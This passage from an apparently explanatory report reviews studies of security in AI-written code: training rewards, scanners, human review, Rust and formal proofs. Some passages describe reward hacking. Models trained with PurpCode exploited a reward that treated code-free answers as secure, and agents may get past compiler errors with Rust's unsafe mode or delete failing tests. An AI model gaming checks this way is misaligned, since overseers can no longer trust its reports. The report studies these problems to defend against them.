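In a different test, programs had to read settings in the YAML format, and 80% of the working Python answers were insecure, compared with none of the JavaScript ones. The JavaScript library is safe by default, whereas the Python task came with an unsafe loader already imported, and most answers used it. About one in five called the library's safe function instead, and all of those were secure. The models could evidently produce the safe call, but they usually used what the task supplied, much as the agents at ETH Zurich did with neighbouring code.

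Path traversal, the flaw in the document importer, was clearly less common in Go. In C and C++, the task included an example that unpacked an archive without checking where the files end up, and models reproduced it. In Python, models called a ready-made function that unpacks everything and did not switch on its filter. Go had neither the example nor such a function, so models had to write the steps themselves and mostly included the check. A convenient function can therefore make code less secure if its default is unsafe.

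These comparisons are less controlled than the ETH Zurich experiments, because languages differ in many ways at once and the researchers tested some flaws with only one or two tasks. But they also read samples of the code and found a specific explanation in each case. They advise developers to put secure functions where the model will see them, and library authors to make the secure call the default. Secure defaults protect more people, including those who have never heard of the flaw.

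### The same application in two frameworks

A web framework, a ready-made foundation for web applications, determines even more of these choices. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) had Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, and Codex, running GPT-5.4, build the same application in FastAPI (Python) and Next.js (JavaScript). In each session, the agent received six requests in a row, for logins, file uploads, search, an admin area, messages from an outside service and launch settings. There were 12 sessions in total, three for each agent in each framework.

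The researchers at Amplifying then ran 33 tests against each finished application. Of these, 25 checked requirements stated in the requests, such as keeping ordinary users out of the administrator's area:

| Framework | Claude Code, average (range) | Codex, average (range) |
|---|---|---|
| FastAPI | 96% (96–96%) | 92% (92–92%) |
| Next.js | 73% (60–92%) | 75% (56–88%) |

Changing the framework made far more difference than changing the agent. The agents' scores on FastAPI differ by four points because of a single test about how the application stores passwords, and Ong and Vikati consider both agents' methods sound. They attribute about half of the gap between frameworks to six tests that FastAPI's built-in features handle. The rest comes from weaker code that the agents wrote for tasks that Next.js does not handle. For example, Next.js does not process uploaded files in the required way,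 and in two of three sessions Claude Code's upload code accepted a program file although the request allowed only two data formats.

The other eight tests checked for protections that the requests had not mentioned, and the agents scored almost the same, with 41.7% for Claude Code and 39.6% for Codex. Every application prevented path traversal. None limited repeated login attempts to slow down password guessing, and only three of the 12 rejected very weak passwords. Static scanners and dependency checkers reported no problems in any of the applications, so they would not have alerted the owner to the missing protections.

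With two frameworks and three sessions for each combination, the study can show a large difference but not rank the agents. It also tested models from the spring of 2026, which newer ones have since replaced. A framework cannot protect parts of the program that bypass it. In two of its six sessions, Codex wrote its own code for login tokens instead of using a library. Ong and Vikati found that the Python version did not check the algorithm named in the token, a check that Python's token library had forced nearly every program in the other study to make.

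## Training for security, memory-safe languages and machine-checked proof

Reminders, clean examples and good frameworks help only in projects where somebody has put them in place. A model trained to write secure code would tend to do so in every project, and a compiler or proof checker can reject code with certain flaws no matter which model wrote it.

### Why passing tests teaches little about security

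Companies train coding models partly by reinforcement learning. The model answers the same task several times, a program gives each answer a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. For code, the reward usually depends on functional tests. Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025), in *PurpCode*, give the formula that one widely used version applies to each answer in a group:

advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − average of all r) / standard deviation of all r

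Suppose a model writes eight document importers. Six work, and two of those also reject file names that lead outside the customer's folder. If the reward is 1 for passing the functional tests and 0 otherwise, all six get an advantage of about 0.58, so training strengthens the four vulnerable importers as much as the two secure ones. If all eight work, they all get an advantage of zero, and the task contributes nothing to training. A secure importer can get a lower reward than a vulnerable one if its security check occasionally rejects a legitimate archive.

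Functional tests penalise some security flaws, such as memory errors, which often crash a program during ordinary use. This may be one reason why the agents Wu and colleagues tested on LSCBench did best on memory safety. But printing a password in a report lowers the model's reward only if a test checks for it. AI companies rarely publish their full rewards, so outsiders cannot measure how much of the gap between working and secure code comes from rewards that miss such flaws.

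### Learning from repaired code

The first training methods used vulnerabilities that developers had already repaired in public projects. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. SVEN (He and Vechev, 2023) leaves the model unchanged and learns a "secure" prefix, a set of numbers that goes in front of the request and steers the model towards safer code. SafeCoder (He and colleagues, 2024) adjusts the model itself, training it on general programming tasks and 465 security examples that cover 23 types of flaw.

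Both projects measured security with a scanner and functionality on a separate set of tasks, so a program could look secure because it no longer worked. Tessa and colleagues retested SVEN, SafeCoder and a method that rewrites the request on 180 Python tasks. They counted code as a success only if it passed scanners, a language model's review and executable tests. Between 37% and 60% of the code that had counted as secure did not work, and scanners alone overstated security by a factor of 7 to 21. The true overstatement is probably smaller, because a single false alarm is enough to fail a good program under this rule.

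*Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) found that such methods had made code secure mostly by removing the code that contained the flaw or by producing irrelevant output.

### Paying for secure code

PurpCode adds a reward for security. It first trains the model on worked examples that state a relevant rule before the code. One rule recommends the restricted YAML parser, which Kimi-K3 did not use in its configuration importer. PurpCode then trains the model on about 78,000 requests designed to elicit insecure code, using Amazon's CodeGuru scanner to evaluate the answers.

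At first, answers without code always counted as secure, and the model learned to exploit this. Liu and colleagues therefore gave the full reward of 1 only to answers containing code in which the scanner found nothing. Insecure code earned 0, and a refusal earned 0.8, because some training requests were malicious and the model should refuse them. Refusing still has a higher expected reward than writing code when the code has less than an 80% chance of passing the scanner. The training also included ordinary programming problems and harmless security questions, and the trained model refused fewer harmless requests than the original did.

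Liu and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in this way and compared it with a SafeCoder version of the same model:

| Test | Original | SafeCoder | PurpCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLMSec: a scanner finds no flaw | 39.6% | 97.9% | 98.4% |
| CyberSecEval: a scanner finds no flaw | 64.9% | 74.4% | 76.6% |
| *CWEval*, Python tasks: tests also run the code | 48.0% | 20.0% | 52.0% |
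| HumanEval+: ordinary programming | 79.9% | 48.8% | 82.4% |
| MBPP+: ordinary programming | 68.5% | 59.0% | 66.4% |

CodeLMSec doesn't use CodeGuru, the scanner used in training, so the model did not merely learn the gaps in CodeGuru's rules. But the gain nearly disappears on *CWEval*. Every score there is a multiple of four, which suggests that the benchmark has 25 tasks and that the gain was only one task. PurpCode did avoid SafeCoder's large loss of functionality, and its effect on ordinary programming was small and mixed.

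Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, replaced the scanner with a language model trained to recognise vulnerabilities. Several of these researchers later built LSCBench. Their method, SecCoderX, starts from known vulnerable code and generates 24,000 requests that might lead a model to make the same mistakes. Writing functional tests for all of them would have cost too much, so the reward instead favours code that resembles what the model wrote before training:

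reward = F + V + L + V · L · (1 + S)

F is 1 for correctly formatted output. V is 2 if the judge finds the code secure and 0 otherwise. L is 1 if the length stays between 30% below and 50% above the original's, −0.5 if the code is somewhat shorter than that, and −2 for larger changes. S measures similarity in structure, from 0 to 1. Three cases show how the formula discourages empty answers:

| Answer, correctly formatted | Reward |
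|---|---|
| Secure, similar length, structural similarity of 0.8 | 7.6 |
| Vulnerable, similar length | 2 |
| Almost no code, so the judge finds nothing wrong | −3 |

The formula also favours a small patch over a better design. An importer that gives every document a unique name might score lower than one with an added check, because its structure differs more from the original. When the researchers removed the similarity term, the code became slightly more secure but less of it worked.

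The paper's reported improvement of about 10% is relative. For a Qwen model with seven billion parameters, the combined score for function and security rose from 32.5% to 35.8%. This score gives partial credit to code that passes some functional tests, so it is not quite a joint pass rate. It is also averaged over two benchmarks, and in one of them a language model estimated whether the code worked. On *CWEval*, which runs the code, the score rose by only 1.4 points for the same model, rose by 3.9 points for a smaller Qwen model and fell by 0.9 for CodeLlama. SecCoderX largely preserved function, which the older methods did not, but its security gains were modest.

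Smaller projects have tried other rewards. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, combined functional tests with a security scanner, but the scanner flagged nothing in their small evaluation, so the effect of the security reward is unknown. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026) rewards individual pieces of an answer. This can show the model where it went wrong, but it depends on a teacher model to judge the pieces correctly.

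### When the judge is wrong

Any reward for secure code depends on a way to detect flaws. On four collections of code, about 41% of the alarms from SecCoderX's judge were false, and it missed about 19% of the vulnerabilities. Much larger commercial models did no better overall. Training against a faulty judge for long enough can teach a model to score well without writing safer code, a problem known as reward overoptimisation.

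Le, Jang and colleagues measured this directly in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026). They trained small Qwen models with a reward that gave equal weight to functional tests and security, and varied only the source of the security score. The three sources were a scanner, a learned judge and FALCON, which attacks the code. FALCON uses a language model to write scripts that call the new code with hostile input. It records what happens, then applies fixed rules to detect crashes and 21 other signs of a successful attack. It discards scripts that perform the forbidden action themselves, since they would make secure code look vulnerable.

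All the models improved by their own training reward. Their joint pass rates on hidden tests were very different:

| Source of the security reward | Three billion parameters | Seven billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Learned judge | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| Scanner | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| Scanner and learned judge | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| FALCON and scanner | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| FALCON and learned judge | 52.0% | 77.3% |

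With the scanner or the learned judge alone, the smaller model's reward kept rising while its results on the hidden tests fell. Combining the two did not help, but adding either one to FALCON did. Running code seems to provide information that reading it does not. In a separate test by Le and colleagues, GPT-5.2 was correct 61% of the time when judging source code and 88% of the time when judging records of a running program.

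Other results show how hard it is to judge code by reading it. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) tested five models on pairs of nearly identical functions, one vulnerable and one not. GLM-4.7 classified both functions correctly in 20.6% of pairs, Claude Opus 4.5 in 9.0% and Qwen's own model in 0.9%. The report calls Qwen's score the best, although higher is better on this measure. Newer models may do better.

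FALCON still counts a program as secure during training if none of its attacks succeeds, and its fixed rules cover known types of misbehaviour. An attack that makes a program run a forbidden command leaves a clear trace, but a page that shows customers one another's addresses may look normal unless somebody has recorded that addresses are private.

### Teaching the model to look for flaws

In *SecPI*, Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026) tried a cheaper approach without reinforcement learning. They selected 1,327 programming problems whose solutions could contain security flaws. They instructed a teacher model, DeepSeek R1, to list possible types of flaw, consider whether each applied, and then write and revise the code. They trained other models on the teacher's reasoning and answers but left out the instructions, so that the models would go through these steps unprompted. Training a model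 with 32 billion parameters cost less than $100.

The joint pass rate on *CWEval* rose by an average of 9.3 percentage points across four models. The strongest model, QwQ 32B, improved from 48.2% to 62.2%. Changes in performance on general programming problems ranged from a loss of 6.8% to a gain of 2%.

The improvement also extended to languages and flaws outside the training data. All the training problems were in Python, yet the joint pass rate on *CWEval*'s other languages rose by 4.5 to 14 points. In another experiment, the researchers trained QwQ only on injection problems and tested it on memory safety. The gain in code that both works and is secure is 9.9 points in the abstract but 8.9 in the paper's table. The table's two rows also seem to be swapped, because they show the joint pass rate above the share of working code that is secure, which is impossible. The size of the gain is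 therefore uncertain, but both measures improved.

Another experiment suggests why the skill transferred. The student model did worse when the teacher's instructions named the actual type of flaw than when the teacher had to find it. Wang and colleagues explain that, when told the type, the teacher skipped the search and treated the flaw as a given requirement, so the student never learned to search. Searching for flaws is useful in many languages, whereas a memorised repair works only where the same flaw appears.

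### Revising code before it is finished

A language model writes code from beginning to end, basing each new piece on what came before, and cannot take back an insecure line within the same answer. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive, Yet Revisable*, trained models to correct such lines by producing a special "revise" signal, repeating the faulty passage and then writing a replacement. A small program makes the substitution before the user sees the code.

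About 1,000 repairs of C and C++ functions were enough to train this behaviour. For a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of answers that passed a scanner rose from 64% to 74% in C and from 76% to 83% in C++. Training on the same repairs without the revision step gave much smaller gains, so the ability to revise seems to matter. The average across four languages that were not in the repair data also rose.

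The method lengthens the output by only about 7%. A comparison system that wrote the code first and then searched for and repaired flaws needed more than twice as much output, and its code was less secure. The model revised 19% of its answers to security tasks but only one answer to the ordinary programming tasks. In a sample of 40 revised answers, a third of the revisions were unrelated to security.

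Yang and colleagues measured function on different tasks from those they used for security, so their results don't show how many secure answers also worked. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) shows that function can decline as security improves. One method that guides a model with a scanner reduced the share of applications open to attack from 32.1% to 22.2%, but the share that worked fell from 65.9% to 48.0%, as some applications no longer started. Across the methods in that paper, security improvements looked much larger when measured by the absence of scanner warnings.

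Coding agents can already reopen a file and change it, so they need this mechanism less than a model that answers once.

### From exercises to whole projects

Most of these gains come from short functions. On BaxBench's complete applications, SecPI raised the joint pass rate by an average of 2.3 points, a quarter of its gain on CWEval. The share of working applications that were secure rose by 23.3 points, which suggests that training made working applications more secure but reduced the number that worked. The models also needed separate training on BaxBench's format before they could produce enough working applications to test.

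Le and colleagues also used FALCON on the large projects in SusVibes, this time without training the models. FALCON attacked each change and returned successful attacks to the agent for repair. The share of tasks that passed the security tests rose by 3 to 5 percentage points across models, with GPT-5.4 going from 20.3% to 25.3%. With the same kind of feedback, models gained 24 to 25 points on *CWEval*. These experiments do not show whether training would scale better than feedback.

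The trained models are also far smaller than the leading commercial ones. At least one large AI company, Alibaba, publishes tests of whether its models write secure code. Its report on Qwen3-Coder-Next includes 53 Java tasks, most of them based on past vulnerabilities at Alibaba. Without a security hint, the model scored 61.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.5. With a hint, Opus led by 73.2 to 69.5. Opus also had a much higher joint pass rate on *CWEval*, 74.8% against 56.3%. Alibaba's own tasks may favour Qwen, but the company published both sets of results, so readers can see that the ranking depends on the test.

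Some security tests in company reports measure how well a model can exploit flaws. The summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 highlights several, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym. That ability may help a model review code, but the reminder experiments showed that models often leave out defences they know. Without published details of the companies' training, it is hard to tell whether their recent progress on secure code came from security rewards or from general improvements in the models.

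### Languages that rule out memory errors

In C and C++, a program can write past the end of the memory set aside for a piece of data, or keep using memory after giving it back. Either mistake can let an attacker take control. Memory-safe languages prevent both. Python, Java, JavaScript and Go do this by checking the bounds of each access and reclaiming memory automatically once nothing refers to it.

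Rust achieves much the same without a garbage collector. Every piece of data has one owner, and Rust frees the memory when the owner goes out of scope. Other parts of the program may borrow the data, but at any time either several can read it or only one can change it. The compiler rejects code that could break these rules. Rust checks array accesses when the program runs and stops the program if one goes past the end of the array.

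Rust suits coding agents because they repair what produces an error, and Rust turns many silent memory flaws into compiler errors. But Rust also has an "unsafe" mode for operations that the compiler cannot check, and an agent could use it to get past an error, much as it might delete a failing test. A project can forbid unsafe code in its own files, but the packages it uses may still contain some.

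The best evidence for Rust comes mainly from software written by people. Vander Stoep (2025) reported in Google's *Rust in Android* that memory flaws had fallen below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time. Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in about five million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. It estimated that such flaws were about 1,000 times as common per line in its C and C++ code. Differences in the code's age and purpose may explain some of that gap, but they can't easily explain one so large.

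But agents have to be able to write the language. BaxBench, which includes Rust, found that models had more trouble producing correct and secure applications in less popular frameworks. Translating old code is harder still. *CRUST-Bench* (Khatry, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) asked models to translate 100 C projects into safe Rust that matched a given interface and passed tests. The best model, OpenAI's o1, succeeded on 15 at the first attempt. That model is now several generations old, so the figure is a poor guide to what current agents can do.

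Memory safety would also leave most of the flaws in this report untouched. The document importer could overwrite another customer's file just as easily in Rust, because writing there is a perfectly valid use of memory. Only 24 of LSCBench's 150 vulnerabilities concern memory. Across all six models, the average joint pass rate was about 21%, and it was 34.3% for memory flaws. If memory-related code were secure whenever it worked, and worked as often as the agents' other code (87%), the overall rate would rise by

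(24 / 150) · (87% − 34.3%) ≈ 8 percentage points

to about 30%. Vibe-coded web applications would gain even less, since they mostly use memory-safe languages already.

### Proving that a program obeys a rule

Formal verification can rule out flaws that no programming language excludes. It requires a specification, which states in a precise language what must be true for every possible input. Someone then writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification. A proof checker accepts the proof only if every step is valid, so an accepted proof is equally trustworthy whether a careful mathematician or an unreliable agent wrote it.

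For the importer, the specification could concern the function that chooses where to put a document:

*For every folder and every name, if the function returns a location, that location is inside the folder.*

The program works out the full location, returns it if it is inside the folder, and otherwise refuses the document. The proof has two cases, which together cover every possible archive. If the program refuses the document, it returns no location, so the rule holds. If it returns a location, it has just checked that the location is inside the folder, so the rule also holds. Without that check, the second case would fail and the proof checker would reject the program.

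A function that refuses every document would also satisfy the rule, so the specification must also require the function to accept every name that stays inside the folder. Even then, the proof depends on how the specification defines "inside". A folder can contain a link to another part of the server. If the specification covers only the text of the location, the checker will accept a program that follows the link and writes outside the folder.

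Writing proofs used to take an enormous amount of work. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system core, needed about 20 person-years to prove properties of fewer than 10,000 lines of code. Language models have reduced this work considerably. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gave models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The success rate was 82% in Dafny, where software finds much of the proof automatically, 44% in Verus, a tool for verifying Rust, and 27% in Lean, where the author usually has to supply more of the proof. The three sets of problems differed, so these figures do not directly rank the languages.

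Those models started with a specification, which a vibe coder would not have. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) also tested whether models could write specifications. On 189 small programming tasks in Lean, about half of the best general-purpose model's specifications were neither too weak nor too strong, and under 5% of its proofs succeeded at the first attempt. Models have since become much better at writing proofs. Writing the specification may now be the harder part, because a proof checker cannot verify that the specification describes what the owner needs.

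### Who states the rule

The main objection to relying on proof is that someone must still specify the right property. All six agents tested on LSCBench let a password appear in a published report. A proof could have prevented this only if someone had specified that the password must stay out of the report, and an agent given that instruction would probably have followed it without a proof.

Supporters of verification reply that many rules are the same for almost every program. Experts can specify once that a visitor's text must never become a database command or that an upload must stay in its folder, and thousands of projects can reuse the specification. This reply is strong for injection and path traversal but weaker for access control, where the rules differ between businesses.

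They also point out that a specification can be much shorter than the program. An agent could draft it and explain it in ordinary language, so the owner would need to review only a few statements instead of thousands of lines of code. A shop owner can judge whether "staff can see every booking, but customers can see only their own" is correct. But the owner has to trust that the formal version means the same thing, and may not notice a missing rule. If the same agent writes the specification and the program, it may overlook the same attack in both, as it can when it writes its own tests.

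A partial specification is still useful. A proof that no archive can make the importer write outside its folder holds even if nobody has considered who may read the documents. But an owner who hears that the software is "verified" may wrongly assume that the proof covers everything.

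## How well reviewers, scanners and second agents catch the flaws

A proof covers only rules that someone has written down formally, and most software has no such rules. Its owners rely on people and tools to check the code after an agent writes it. If those checks work, insecure drafts may do little harm. Human programmers make mistakes too, and companies use code review and testing to catch them.

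How good the checks need to be depends on how bad the drafts are. Let v be the share of working features that are vulnerable, c the share of flaws that the checks catch, and f the share of caught flaws that somebody then repairs correctly. With at most one flaw per feature,

share still vulnerable at release = v · (1 − c · f)

On LSCBench's unusually risky tasks, about 72% of the working features that the best agents wrote were vulnerable. Checks that caught 70% of those flaws and led to correct repairs for 90% of the ones caught would still leave about 27% of the features vulnerable.

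### Reviewers with twice as much to read

The most detailed evidence on human review comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set engineers a target of merging twice as many pull requests within a year with AI's help. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, and by the end of the period the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change did not rise.

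Review changed much more:

| Pull requests with | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The total number of pull requests also tripled, so the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. Reviewers left written comments on about two thirds more pull requests than before, but the amount of code grew much faster. After adjusting for author, month and size, AI-authored pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than others and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review, so reviewers were not approving them more readily.

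The flat revert rate is reassuring about ordinary bugs but is very little evidence about security, because teams revert a change when they notice that something has gone wrong. Nobody would have reason to revert the vulnerable document importer until an attacker or a researcher found the flaw. He and colleagues also looked for extra bug fixes in the 7 and 14 days after a merge and found none, but a vulnerability can go unnoticed for years. They warn that these measures miss defects and incidents, and conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly.

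Open-source reviewers face a similar load. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 reviewers said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. Some of these may have been simple changes, but volume is not the only problem. In the pull requests that Sakib and colleagues studied, most of the real hard-coded passwords and keys went unreported, although these are among the easier flaws to spot.

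Approval also means little if the reviewer doesn't understand the code. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found that human review comments per line had declined in leading open-source AI projects as output grew. They propose that independent auditors pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI assistance. Work on it would stop until someone could. They designed the proposal for AI companies' own research, but the problem applies to any team that merges code it hasn't understood. The paper also cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which AI use impaired developers' ability to read and debug code, which reviewers need to do.

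### People who write with an assistant

Developers who work with an AI assistant are also reviewers, because they decide which suggestions to keep. The best-known experiment on how this affects security is Perry, Srivastava and colleagues' *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022). Of its 47 participants, mostly students, 33 could use an assistant based on an early OpenAI model. Those 33 wrote less secure code on four of five tasks but, on average, rated their answers as more secure than the other participants rated theirs.

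One task was to open files only from a given folder, which requires the same defence as the importer. Only 12% of people with the assistant wrote a secure solution, compared with 29% of those without it. The assistant's code often checked that a path began with the folder's name but not where the path led.

The sample was small, and after adjustment for participants' backgrounds, the overall difference in security narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). Other early experiments gave different results. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reviews one with 58 students that found at most a 10% increase in critical security bugs, and another with 25 participants that found Copilot improved security on the harder problem.

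Mousavi and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 44 professional developers, who each wrote one program with Copilot and another without it. One program had to open an encrypted connection, and the other had to read a user's Gmail account with permission. Copilot raised the share of developers who completed the harder Gmail task from 45% to 91%. It had no significant effect on security, but nobody wrote a fully secure program with or without it. Because security was so poor in both conditions, the experiment could hardly have detected harm from Copilot.

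The developers knew that the researchers would assess security, yet only two deliberately raised it with Copilot. One of them asked Copilot for a security review and received sensible recommendations but did not apply them. Across both tasks, developers recognised their own program as insecure in only 11 of 88 self-assessments.

A larger experiment produced results somewhat more favorable to AI. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) asked 159 developers to build a small website with logins, using the free version of Google's Gemini, the paid version or no AI. Among those whose website worked, security scores averaged 2.07 out of 5 with free Gemini, 2.26 with the paid version and 1.81 without AI. These differences were not statistically significant, but more experienced programmers wrote significantly safer code.

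| Share of working websites with the flaw | Without AI | With Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40.4% | 18.7% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 10.5% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 75.5% |
| Cross-site request forgery (another site acts in the visitor's name) | 96% | 94.5% |
| Poor input validation | 83% | 84% |

Gemini may have helped developers secure passwords and databases, which have familiar defences, but it made almost no difference to the other flaws. The two newer experiments therefore do not confirm that AI makes a developer's code less secure, but they show that developers who see every suggestion and have been told that security matters still let most of these flaws through. All three experiments used assistants rather than today's agents, which produce far more code between human decisions.

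Developers may also overrate their ability to review. *Insecure by design?*, by Glas, Nirschl and colleagues, cites interviews in which developers were confident they would catch security flaws in AI output but did worse than they expected.

### What a scanner can see

A static scanner can check every change, however many there are. The simplest scanners break a program into its grammatical parts and look for dangerous patterns, such as a call to an unsafe parser. More advanced ones, such as CodeQL, trace data through the program. Their rules list the places where outside data enters, the operations where it could do damage and the functions that make the data safe. The scanner reports a problem if data can get from an entry point to a dangerous operation without passing through one of those functions.

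With suitable rules, such a scanner could catch the flawed importer, because the importer passes the names in the archive straight to an operation that writes files. It could not detect that staff can read customers' documents when they shouldn't, because the code that shows them a document contains no dangerous operation and only the owner knows the rule. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* lists missing authorisation checks and errors in business logic among the flaws that pattern rules cannot detect.

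Scanners also miss many flaws they could in principle detect. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite an older test of code from GitHub Copilot, in which CodeQL found the targeted flaw in 18.46% of samples and manual inspection found it in 73.84%. Even if every CodeQL alarm was correct, CodeQL caught only a quarter as many flawed samples as manual inspection.

A more recent test had a better but still poor result. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, checked 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o by hand and found the targeted flaw in 39%. They compared these judgements with CodeQL and another widely used scanner, Semgrep. Their figures for programs that both scanners flagged also make it possible to work out how well the two would do together:

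| | CodeQL | Semgrep | Either one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of vulnerable programs it flagged | 34% | 54% | 58% |
| Share of its alarms that were correct | 67% | 52% | about 50% |

Semgrep found 54% of the flaws and CodeQL found 34%. Together they found 58%, so adding CodeQL to Semgrep raised the detection rate by only four percentage points. If the two scanners had missed flaws independently of each other, together they would have found about 70% (1 − 0.66 · 0.46). They found fewer because Semgrep also detected most of the flaws that CodeQL did.

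Scanners did better in other tests. In *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026), CodeQL agreed with manual inspection on 37 of 40 programs. That study used rules for the specific flaws in its benchmark, and CodeQL's developers had already corrected known errors in those rules. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) found that 82% of CodeQL's alarms and 74% of Semgrep's were correct, but checking alarms cannot show how many flaws the scanners missed. Scanners seem to work well when their rules fit the flaws in the code, but a project's owner usually does not know in advance which flaws the code will have.

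False alarms become a bigger problem when most code is harmless. In Firouzi and Ghafari's test, CodeQL flagged about 11% of the secure programs. At the same rates, in a project with 1,000 functions, 50 of them vulnerable, CodeQL would find 17 of the 50 and raise about 100 false alarms. The real number of false alarms would probably be lower, because many functions contain no risky operation. But a team that has looked into dozens of false alarms may stop reading the scanner's alerts, and *OpenAnt* (2026) describes this loss of trust as a key barrier to using scanners.

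*Cross-Cutting Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Code via Metamorphic Testing* (2026) confirms that scanners miss flaws in access rules. In an experiment with 3,700 pieces of AI-written code, four scanners together flagged 34.2% of the samples, while a method that checks whether code satisfies certain security relations flagged 68.8%. Some of the difference may be false alarms by the second method. But the scanners detected none of the login bypasses it reported, so a clean scan is no evidence that the access rules are right.

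### Agents that look for flaws

Unlike a fixed rule, a language model can take into account what code is for. Anthropic released Claude Code Security as a limited preview in February 2026. According to *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, the tool examines how parts of a program interact and how data moves between them. It then rechecks each suspected flaw to filter out false alarms, rates the flaw's severity and its own confidence in the finding, and proposes a repair for a person to approve. OpenAI offers a similar tool, Codex Security.

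Anthropic's tool, using Claude Opus 4.6, reportedly found more than 500 vulnerabilities in open-source software, some of which experts had missed for decades. That figure doesn't include the flaws the tool missed or the false alarms it raised. In NYU's *Claude Code Security Shows Promise, Not Perfection*, Justin Cappos, a professor who helped the American defence research agency DARPA design a competition for AI security tools, says that such tools did better than expected at finding and repairing complex vulnerabilities, but he calls many AI-generated bug reports "a lot of junk".

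Attacking the running program can filter out many false alarms. In Deng and colleagues' audit of vibe-coded applications, probing the live websites raised the share of suspected flaws that proved real from 56% to 92%. Claude Code Security analyzes source code and, as CSIS points out, cannot easily determine whether an attacker could exploit a flaw in the running system. It also lacks access to many settings and login arrangements outside the code.

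Finding a flaw helps only if somebody repairs it properly. Mousavi and colleagues asked Copilot to review the code from 38 of their developers' sessions and improve its security. Copilot corrected 13 of 14 insecure choices of encryption standard, but only 42% of the programs that failed to check the server's name. In the Gmail task, it neither added nor mentioned three missing protections in the login process. Copilot was running GPT-4o at the time. A current model would probably do better, but the benchmark results suggest it would also handle familiar defences best.

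Agents can introduce new problems when they do security work. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) ran Semgrep on 675 such pull requests and found that 15.4% introduced at least one new warning. Given Semgrep's error rate, many of these warnings may be false alarms, and Semgrep may have missed other flaws. A repair needs the same functional and security tests as the original code.

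### Why a good finder can be a poor author

A model can find flaws that experts overlooked for decades and still write new ones, because finding flaws and writing secure code have different standards of success. A tool that catches 30% of 2,000 flaws makes 600 discoveries, even though it misses 1,400. If an agent avoids 30% of the flaws it could make, it still writes mostly vulnerable code.

The finder also has an easier starting point because it is told that security is the goal, whereas the author is usually asked for a feature. Even a brief reminder about security made most models' code safer on LSCBench, and agents often recognise their own flaws when asked to review their work. A finder can also test a suspected flaw by trying an attack, and a crash or a stolen file confirms it, while an author who has not thought of the attack sees only passing functional tests.

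Both jobs are difficult when nobody has stated the rule the program should follow. CSIS lists a weak grasp of what a program is meant to do among the limits of AI reviewers. Old memory flaws are easier to identify in this respect, because no owner wants a program to write past the end of its memory.

Researchers test finding flaws and writing secure code separately because the tests need different materials. In a test of finding flaws, the model gets a program with a known flaw and must report, exploit or repair it. For example, Santos de Moura and colleagues describe SEC-bench, which scores agents on exploiting and repairing flaws from real CVE reports. In a test of writing secure code, such as LSCBench, the model gets a description of code it has yet to write. A high score on one kind of test is weak evidence about the other, so buyers can't assume that a model that is good at finding flaws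 also writes secure code.

Firouzi and Ghafari checked programs that GPT-4o had written, criticised and then improved, and 39% still contained the targeted flaw. When the criticism named a particular line, function or type of flaw, 64% of the programs were secure, compared with 56% when it gave only general advice. Specific criticism may have caused some of that difference, or it may have been easier to give on easier tasks.

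### What OWASP and AWS advise

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, recommends starting the checks before any code exists. In its *Balancing speed and safety*, the agent first turns the request into a specification of what must change and what must stay the same, and a person reviews it. For the importer, one line might be "When a document's name leads outside the customer's folder, the system shall refuse it." A reviewer is far more likely to notice that this line is missing from a one-page specification than that the check is missing from a thousand lines of code. Of all the checks here, reviewing the specification is the most likely to catch an unstated policy.

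AWS recommends scanning the agent's code for passwords, insecure patterns, vulnerable packages and dangerous server settings, and blocking its release if a scan finds anything critical. A second agent then compares the code with the specification. AWS advises using a different model for the second agent, because two sessions of the same model can miss the same flaws. Most changes also need a person's approval, especially those that affect security.

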